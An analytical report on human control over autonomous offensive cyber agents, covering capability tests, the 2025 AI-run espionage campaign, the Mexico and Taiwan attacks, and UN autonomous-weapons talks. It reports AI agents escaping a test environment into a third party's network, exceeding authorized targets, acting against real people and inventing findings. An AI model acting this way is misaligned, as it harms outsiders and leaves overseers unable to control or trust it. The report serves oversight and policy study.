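# Keeping Humans in Control of Autonomous Offensive Cyber Agents

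## What autonomous offensive cyber agents are and which decisions people can keep

An autonomous offensive cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of an intrusion into computers without a person approving each step. An offensive cyber operation is any action that enters, spies on, disrupts or damages a computer system without its owner's consent. Intelligence services and armed forces run such operations against other states, and criminals run them for money. Security firms use much the same software with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an intruder does. Until recently, people did most of the thinking in this work and used software for the repetitive parts. That changed in 2026. The strongest AI models can now break into a simulated company network without human help, and attackers have begun to run agents against real networks. The practical question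 is which decisions people should still make, and how to arrange an operation so that they do make them.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Intrusions tend to go through the same stages, whoever carries them out. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the US consultancy Booz Allen, lists seven, but four are enough here: reconnaissance, entry, movement and effect.

During reconnaissance, the intruder learns which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. Entry comes next, perhaps through a stolen password or an unrepaired flaw, and the intruder then sets up a way to return. The first machine is seldom the one that matters, so the intruder moves through the network towards the operation's goal, gathering more passwords and acquiring administrator rights. The effect comes last. It may be the theft of documents, files locked for ransom or a machine that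 stops working. If the aim is to keep access for later, there may be no visible effect.

The same access usually allows both spying and sabotage, which matters a good deal for control. Someone who can read a database as its administrator can generally delete it too, and doing so may take only a single command.

### Scripts and agents

Automation by itself is old. A scripted tool follows instructions that its author wrote in advance, such as to try a particular step if the machine responds a certain way and otherwise stop. Such scripts can be very elaborate. Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and altered the settings of its centrifuges, spread through the plant's network by itself and stayed inactive wherever it did not find a particular Siemens program. Its authors had set these rules before they released it, but it still spread to computers in several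 other countries.

An AI agent combines a large language model with a program, called a scaffold, that supplies memory, tools and a rule for when to stop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent reads its task, retrieves stored information, reasons about it, makes a plan, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and evaluates its own output before the next round. In an intrusion, the agent might run a scan, get a list of machines and choose its next action based on that list. Because nobody writes this sequence in advance, the operator who set the goal may be unable to say which machines the agent will touch while pursuing it. A reviewer can in principle read a script and see every decision in it, but before an agent starts, the reviewer can see only its goal, its tools and any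 limits placed on them.

Those limits belong mostly in the scaffold, because a model's own refusals are a weak check. Shahriar and colleagues describe a study in which models often refused offensive tasks when researchers prompted them directly, but completed the same tasks inside an agent framework. But a scaffold can also block every connection to an address outside an approved list.

International lawyers draw the line differently. They have no agreed definition of "autonomous cyber capabilities", but a working definition covers software agents programmed to carry out specific tasks through cyberspace "without real-time human control or oversight", whether or not they use AI. This includes Stuxnet but excludes an agent that stops for approval at every step, however capable its model. The law of armed conflict requires judgements, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.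 A commander can make these judgements in advance and have them written into the software, but they remain valid only while circumstances stay the same. AI adds a difficulty because a system that adapts as it operates is harder to predict.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while an agent runs. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before taking certain kinds of action. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, a person sets the goal and starts the agent, but nobody can intervene during the run, and the person learns afterwards what happened. People use the same terms in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the broader demand is for "meaningful human control".

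Applying these labels to a whole system is usually a mistake, because one agent may scan machines with nobody watching, use a stolen password under supervision, and stop for a human decision before it changes any data. The label "on the loop" may also overstate how much control a supervisor has. If commands go by too fast to read, the supervisor can intervene but has no good way of knowing when to do so.

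### Three decisions

An agent can take far more small actions than anyone could sensibly approve one by one. Three kinds of decision deserve separate treatment because mistakes in them tend to harm people who had no part in the plan, or to be very hard to undo.

Target selection is the choice of which computers, accounts or networks an operation acts against. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to test its booking website, and the firm's agent finds a password there that also opens an outside billing company's server. Using the password would make that server a target, although the billing company has not agreed to be tested.

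Escalation can mean a move to more intrusive or damaging effects, or a rise in conflict between states caused by an operation. For example, an agent assigned to read one manager's email might also have permission to shut down the whole mail server. If it does so, covert spying becomes an outage that everybody notices. If one government is spying on another, the outage may also give the target a reason to retaliate.

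Self-propagation is when software copies itself to other machines without a new human command. For example, a program on one office laptop copies itself into a shared folder, and then onto the laptop of each colleague who opens the folder. By the time one of them takes their laptop to a client, the person who started the program may not know which machines it is on.

The categories overlap, since a program that copies itself also selects targets. Still, an operator can control one without controlling another. Stuxnet's developers controlled what it would damage quite tightly but had much less control over where it spread.

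### What agents can do now

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Others are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in spring 2026 that the Anthropic model succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate intrusion that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version soon did better, completing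 The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, an industrial range the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

These ranges were easier than real networks. AISI explains that they begin after the intruder has gained access, so they do not test whether a model can break in. Their designers had arranged the weaknesses into a chain that led to the goal. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

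AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also reports that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

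A model that gets through a hardened network twelve times out of twelve does not struggle much with long-term planning or recovering from errors, at least over several hours. As recently as July 2026, *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) said that the most advanced systems still struggled with both, a common judgement that summer. The paper also said that Mythos Preview had struggled against an actively defended environment, but AISI's account of that test describes no such environment. None of the AISI results settles how these models fare against a team that fights back.

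Results on real products are less even. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a test in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier.

Attackers do not need the best model. Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in 2025 in which its own model did most of the tactical work. In September 2026, attacks had not yet risen to match the official warnings (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) traces this rise to agent frameworks originally designed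 for security testing. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new; agents had changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks.

An agent skilled at breaking into systems will not necessarily stay within the ones it was assigned. Booz Allen reports that in July 2026 a model under test escaped its test environment and broke into a production network belonging to a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task, in a small number of runs. AISI had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the remedies: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and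 a redesign of the tests.

OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement in target selection, but because two models from the same company can differ this much, an operator who changes an agent's model has to check the agent's behaviour again.

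### Highly autonomous agents and the 2028–2030 forecast

In March 2026 policy researchers named a more demanding threshold, the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA. A HACCA can start and sustain a whole campaign against well-defended networks without human supervision. To qualify, a system must at least match what about ten experienced hackers could do over several months with a budget of up to $1 million. It must also keep itself going by obtaining computing power and money, coordinating many copies of itself, and evading attempts to shut it down.

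The researchers estimated that such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They based this on when AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human professional one month, or roughly 192 working hours. In software engineering, the best model of December 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of 6 hours 34 minutes, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, just under five more doublings would bring it to one month in late 2028. For cyber tasks, the length was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, with a doubling time of eight months, so a little over seven doublings would bring it to one month in the spring of 2030.

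The doubling times have shortened since. In February 2026, AISI estimated 4.7 months for cyber tasks, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also beat that trend. For software, AISI derives 4.2 months from data gathered by METR, a research non-profit. Using these rates in the same calculation moves the cyber date from 2030 to about the spring of 2028, and the software date to the second half of 2027. These estimates are rough, since the newer rates refer to 80% reliability and the original starting points to 50%. AISI's tasks are also becoming too short to measure the most capable models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks above eight hours every time.

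Agents are gaining the intrusion abilities in the definition of a HACCA sooner than forecast, but there is much less evidence about whether they can sustain themselves. Neither the task suites nor a five-hour run in a simulated network measures whether an agent can stay hidden for months or keep a population of copies working together, so these results cannot be used to predict when a full HACCA will exist.

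### How much authority designers give their agents

Shahriar and colleagues sorted research systems by how far each may act without a person, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems (47) | Defensive systems (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Do parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
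| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human intervention | 39 | 5 |

The top level includes 83% of the offensive systems and 14% of the defensive ones. The levels describe how much authority designers grant, and the same model can drive a level 1 assistant or a level 3 agent, so Shahriar and colleagues rightly do not read this gap as a difference in skill.

Defenders work on live systems, where disconnecting the wrong machine can interrupt a business. Researchers who build attacking agents mostly run them in sandboxes, where a wrong move does no harm and an approval step only slows the experiment. The counts therefore reflect research habits and are weak evidence of how armed forces or commercial testers set up their agents.

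In the same survey, Shahriar and colleagues found 52 papers on discovering vulnerabilities and 50 on exploiting them, but only 13 on what an intruder does after entry, 3 on extracting data and 2 on keeping access. Choices about escalation arise mostly in these less-studied later stages.

### What the UN norms ask of states

No international rule makes up for the missing approval steps. The UN's voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace date from 2015, when a group of governmental experts agreed on eleven of them and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under these norms, for example, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, harm other countries' emergency response teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and report software vulnerabilities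 responsibly. The norms are not legally binding, and none of them mentions autonomy, artificial intelligence or human approval. They apply whatever tool a state uses, so they cover an agent's attack on a power grid as they would an attack carried out by people. The problem is wording such as "intentionally" and "knowingly". If an agent disables a hospital server that nobody had in mind, the state behind it can answer that it neither intended the damage nor knew of it. The norms leave open whether deciding to launch such an agent is enough to count as intent.

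## What people decided in the AI-run espionage campaign disclosed in 2025

An operator can keep making decisions while an agent runs. The fullest public record of this comes from a September 2025 espionage campaign whose operators used Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in the middle of that month, spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts, and published its findings in November. It attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

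Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The report confirms a handful of successful intrusions but does not explain why the other attempts failed.

### Where the agent had to wait

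The attackers built a program around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, assigned them to several copies of the model and tracked the results. Anthropic describes six phases of the campaign.

| Phase | What people decided | What Claude did | Did the agent wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing a target | Which organization to attack | Almost nothing | It had no target until a person entered one |
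| 2. Reconnaissance | Nothing beyond the first instruction | Catalogued systems and looked for weak points, at several targets in parallel | No |
| 3. Finding and exploiting flaws | Whether to go ahead with the break-in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested a way to exploit it, reported, then broke in | Yes, before active exploitation |
| 4. Stolen credentials and movement | Whether to use them, and whether to enter particularly sensitive systems | Collected credentials, worked out what each one opened, mapped the internal network | Yes, though how often is unclear |
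| 5. Collecting data | What to take and keep | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Yes, before the final removal of data |
| 6. Documentation | Nothing | Wrote records that let another operator take over | No |

The table lists four kinds of human decision, including the choice of target. This fits Anthropic's estimate, in a shorter summary, of perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. Each campaign began when an operator entered a target, so 30 completed campaigns would have needed 120 to 180 decisions. The real number was probably lower because most of the intrusions failed.

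Some of the approvals came after Claude had already acted. In Anthropic's example of the third phase, a person reviewed the findings after Claude had tested its exploit against the target and seen from the responses that it worked. In its example of the fifth phase, Claude logged into a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before a person approved what to take. Anthropic lists no approval for creating the hidden account, which was an escalation because it changed the victim's system.

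Anthropic's account of the stolen credentials is also not quite consistent. According to the overview, people authorized their use for moving through a network. According to the description of that phase, Claude tested them across internal systems on its own, while people reviewed the collected credentials and authorized only entry to particularly sensitive systems. This matters for target selection because each time the agent tries a credential, it chooses another account or machine.

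### What the 80–90% figure measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It bases these figures on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but does not say what unit of work it counted.

Claude's share of the work depends on whether it is measured by time or by actions. In the exploitation example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the database example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples was therefore between 86% and 99%. Its share of the actions would be above 99%, since people gave a few approvals while Claude made thousands of requests. Anthropic's lower figure presumably accounts for human work that the examples omit, such as setting up a campaign.

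Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only how the group used Claude, so it would have missed much of that work. The operators also had to build their framework and choose their targets, and Anthropic has evidence suggesting that they later handed their access to other teams. Even a complete count of the work would be a poor measure of people's control, because entering the name of a chemical company takes a few seconds and leads to everything the agent does to that company.

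The request rate is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that the AI was making decisions. Anthropic's summary at first reported thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody types that fast, but ordinary network scanners are faster still and make no real decisions. Anthropic's better evidence is that far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that the model was analysing stolen material and not just explaining things to a human reader.

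### False findings at the approval points

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to validate every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by the security firm Irregular, accepts Anthropic's account and adds that the checking slowed the campaign down.

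Operators took between two and twenty minutes to approve steps, which leaves little time for careful checking. At each approval point, the operator was reading Claude's report on its own work. An operator can quickly test whether a password opens an account, but checking several hours of analysis takes much longer. Either the operators did their checking where Anthropic could not see it, which would mean humans did a larger share of the work than estimated, or they approved some steps based on claims that nobody had checked.

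Operators would also notice some errors far more easily than others. A false password fails the first time someone uses it. But if the agent reports that a supplier's server belongs to the target, the break-in works just as well, and the operators may never discover the mistake.

Invented results are probably less of an obstacle now than in 2025. A model that completes AISI's hardened range in every run must be discarding most of its false leads without help.

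### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers criticised the report. Their most practical complaint concerned indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders can look for in their own systems. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none, and Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a political motive. The Stack reported that he told a US senator that the senator was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

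Other critics doubted how autonomous the campaign was. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. Several researchers added that agents at the time could not carry out long sequences of steps without human input, and that the attackers had used familiar tools.

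Anthropic's report addresses some of this. The company had notified affected organizations and the authorities and had shared information with industry partners, so some technical evidence may have circulated privately. It agreed that the tools were mostly standard open-source ones, and said the novelty was in how the attackers had connected them. It also reported the approvals and the errors itself. Some later accounts claimed more autonomy than Anthropic did. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute, says Anthropic reported a "fully automated" attack. That phrase does not fit an agent that stopped for permission before breaking in. A military planner who took it literally might conclude that approval points are impractical in such operations, but these attackers kept several, which added minutes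 to each intrusion.

The doubts about capability look weaker after what agents did in tests and in real attacks during 2026. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes the campaign in retrospect as something like an experiment, error-prone and noisy but sometimes successful, and that seems about right. The complaint about missing indicators still stands, and outsiders cannot check the 80–90% figure. But the uncertainty about who decided what is mostly in one direction, because if the critics are right, people made more of the decisions than Anthropic reported. The approvals are also the part of the campaign that Anthropic was best placed to observe, because an agent's request for a decision and the operator's answer would both pass through Claude.

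### Who directed the agents in Mexico and Taiwan

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Gambit Security investigated and found that the attacker had compromised at least nine public bodies and taken 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* attributes about 75% of the remote commands to Claude Code.

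The share is not far below Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, but this attacker was much more involved. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) mentions more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, an average of at least 20 a day over the seven weeks. Gambit also found manual techniques alongside the automated ones. An Anthropic representative said in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) that Claude sometimes refused a request even after the campaign was under way. According to ThePrint, the attacker asked ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. The attacker directed the AI closely for weeks, and this human control did not protect the people whose tax records the attacker took.

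The attack on Taiwan in July 2026 involved less human direction than GTG-1002. Dream, an Israeli AI company, reconstructed it from an archive of files the agents left behind. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and extracted about 2,500 personnel records, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). CNN reports that experts believe this was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous" in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, and stresses that such a system needs a lot of careful adjustment before it works. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs described the attack as a hybrid of manual operations and AI agents.

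The security researcher Cris Thomas pointed out to Blanchard and Satter (2026), in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, that somebody had to choose whom to attack and give the agents an objective. After that, the agents may have had considerable influence over target selection. The operation began at one government web portal and spread to the government's IT suppliers, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents chose which systems to map and when to move into new sectors.

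That may overstate the agents' autonomy. The attack came in 12 waves, and an operator could have redirected it between any two of them. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, and no other firm had published a study of the archive when Tenable wrote its analysis. None of these accounts describes an approval point like the ones in GTG-1002. If there was none, no person named the suppliers and energy companies as targets.

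### Whom an approval point protects

The operators of GTG-1002 kept approval points for their own benefit. These could be called operational approval points, because they let an operator prevent mistakes that would hurt the operation, such as getting caught early or wasting a day on a worthless database. A protective approval point lets someone stop the agent to protect the people it could harm, including people who have nothing to do with the target. Both kinds can occur at the same step and look identical in a log, but the approver would refuse for different reasons.

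Before a break-in, the attackers had reason to ask whether the flaw was real and whether using it would give them away. A reviewer looking after third parties would also ask who owns the system and what would stop working if the exploit crashed it. In the earlier hospital example, the password also opened the billing company's server. An attacker would welcome that access, but the reviewer would tell the agent to leave the server alone.

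Attackers' self-interest sometimes protects outsiders, as when a spy avoids crashing a hospital's server in order to stay hidden, but the protection lasts only as long as the interest does. In GTG-1002, attackers had an interest in keeping people involved partly because Claude's results needed checking. They have less reason to do so as agents become more reliable. In the July 2026 intrusion described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, the operator ran the agent in a mode that turns off its approval prompts. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* notes that a short built-in list of forbidden actions, such as wiping a file system, still applies in that mode. Hermes is open-source, so a determined operator could presumably remove the list too.

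Approval points meant to prevent harm therefore have to come from someone with a reason to keep them when they are inconvenient. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, which discusses all three campaigns, proposes safeguards for a planned US programme in which private firms would hack foreign criminal groups under government control. The safeguards include a narrower list of permitted targets, tamper-proof logs, a way for operators to shut the agent down, and reports to congressional committees when an operation exceeds its limits. The logs and reports would let outsiders, who gain nothing from the operation's success, see what its approvers had allowed.

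## What the autonomous-weapons debate means by human control

An approval point protects outsiders only if the person approving knows enough to refuse. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued since 2013, mostly with drones and missiles in mind, about how much that person must know and how close to the act the decision must come. They usually call the requirement "meaningful human control", but they agree on the phrase far more than on what it means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, attribute part of the phrase's success to its "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments with very different positions discuss it.

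### Five tests of control

The British organization Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal review of new weapons, made "meaningful human control" central to the debate. From 2013 it argued that the law should require such control over each individual attack. Under this standard, the people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. One of them must start the attack by a deliberate act, and they must answer for the outcome. A reviewer applies these requirements to one attack at a time.

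Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 paper for Article 36. They argued that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that its user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. Someone must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and there must be accountability. They warned against defining "attack" so broadly that one approval covers a long series of strikes. A weapon would therefore fail their test if it went on to a second attack in circumstances that nobody had considered.

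The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If commanders would spare a building because it is a clinic, the system has to act differently when the building is a clinic. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A reviewer can test tracking by changing one morally relevant fact in a simulation and seeing whether the behaviour changes, and can check tracing by asking for the name of the responsible person. A system can meet both conditions without constant supervision, and having a person approve every step does not guarantee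 that it meets them.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, studied how armed forces choose targets in practice. Staff set objectives, develop and vet targets, match weapons to them and plan the mission, and a commander decides. A pilot who then releases a bomb on preset coordinates may never see the target. Ekelhof concluded that control is spread over this whole process, so looking only at the last person in it is misleading. A reviewer using her approach would list the decisions in the process, record who makes each one, and identify which ones the machine takes over.

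Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning matters but object to confining all human control to that stage, an approach they associate with the Dutch government. Planning helps little when a weapon pursues targets that appear after launch, and relying on it alone leaves the weapon unrestrained from then on. They also think a single strict rule for every weapon would be wrong, because a system that shoots down incoming rockets needs less supervision than one that searches for targets in a town. They use five levels of control for weapons, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The last column gives each level's nearest equivalent in a network.

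| Level | Control over a weapon | Nearest equivalent for a network agent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A person picks the machine and starts each action |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | The agent lists machines it could enter and a person picks one |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | The agent picks the next machine and waits |
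| L4 | A program selects and attacks while a person can abort | The agent moves by itself while a person watches |
| L5 | A program does both, following goals set beforehand | The agent receives a goal and nobody intervenes |

The default is L1 or L2, but states could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules about the mission, its location and the weapon's behaviour. L3 may be enough when people have already identified and mapped the target, and L4 when a system defends an occupied site or vehicle. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5. They also treat learned decision-making and swarming as reasons for more control, because both make behaviour harder to predict. Any agent built on a language model relies on learned decision-making, and the attackers in Taiwan ran up to eight agents at once.

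### The American wording

The US Defense Department uses the word "judgment" instead of "control". Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can differ from one weapon to another, and a commander may exercise this judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon, well before it selects a target.

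The US government made a decent argument for this wording in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It pointed out that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with very little judgement. Some of the two-minute approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign may have been reflexive in this way. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a reviewer cannot fail a system on it alone. Other parts of the directive are easier to apply. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

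None of this binds a cyber agent, because the 2023 text exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", along with items such as mines and unguided munitions. It gives no reason. One guess is that military cyber operations have their own approval procedures. The text may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

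### Where the Geneva talks stand

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

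The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and number of engagements. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and people should be able to deactivate it in time. A cyber operator could adopt most of these measures almost unchanged, replacing the area with a range of network addresses and the number of engagements with a maximum number of machines. The general phrase was less settled than the list of measures. Delegations had debated its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

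By the final session, in September 2026, many delegations thought they were close to agreement. On 3 September the Dutch chair circulated a compromise text, having removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

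The deletions came the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan, drawing on the same investigation, adds that the requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation were also removed, and that each country brought roughly ten lawyers to the drafting. The loss of the review requirement matters most for network agents, because the accounts of the Taiwan attack mention no human review of the agent's choice of target.

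Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from 42 in 2025 to over 70 by September 2026. In November, at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

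But the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and the majority gave up one element after another to get Russia and the United States to agree. At around two in the morning on the last night, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the states had removed both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of undecided legal status.

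The United States had also opposed a specific mandate for a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), which quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the outcome "a significant step forward". That seems generous, because any member can prevent the drafting process from producing binding rules. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, was still asking for "meaningful human control" (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

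### Whether the draft reaches software

The report adopted in September describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The attack must also be of a kind that "results in loss of life", so an agent that can only copy documents or lock a database falls outside the description. The December 2025 draft had no such condition in its main definition, and it expressly included systems used only to damage objects.

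An agent that could switch off the power to a hospital is a harder case. People might die, but the definition also requires at least one "weapon" and leaves open whether software alone can be one.

The definition of an autonomous weapon may also cover software connected to one. The lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. On a literal reading, anything capable of feeding data into an autonomous weapon's targeting could count as part of the weapon, and might then need a legal review. An agent that breaks into an air-defence network and passes the radar's position to a drone could therefore fall under the definition, although the same agent stealing the same data for an intelligence report would not. Because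 the definition depends on what the software is connected to, it is a poor guide to how much supervision an intrusion needs.

### How well the standard transfers

The most common objection to applying the standard in cyberspace is that cyber operations rarely kill. That is true, but after criminals attacked a London blood-testing provider in 2024, a hospital trust found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. The objection weakens one of the three main arguments for human control, that leaving a machine to decide on someone's life violates human dignity. The other two, about complying with the law and having somebody to hold responsible, apply even when nobody dies. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want a moral agent to make decisions that affect people's property, which would include much of what an intruder does.

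Unlike an explosion, some cyber effects can be reversed. An operator who locks a database and keeps the key can unlock it later. This is a good reason to require less approval beforehand, provided that the operator can undo the effect and will notice when to do so. But unlocking the database does not undo the harm if an ambulance arrived late while it was locked, and a victim cannot erase what an intruder learned from stolen records.

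Speed is a weaker objection to human control than it looks, at least for attackers. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for several hours and the human decision added only minutes. An attacker who has spent weeks on preparation can usually wait that long. The objection is stronger in defence, where an intruder may destroy data within seconds. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome relies on similar reasoning.

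Secrecy causes two problems. An agent that asks for approval has to send a message, which the target may notice, and an agent in a network without an outside connection may be unable to ask at all. Stuxnet's developers dealt with this by specifying in advance the conditions under which it would act. Secrecy also hides the operation from everyone who might hold the operator to account. A state can satisfy the tracing condition internally, with a named officer who understands the agent, while the people harmed never learn which state was responsible.

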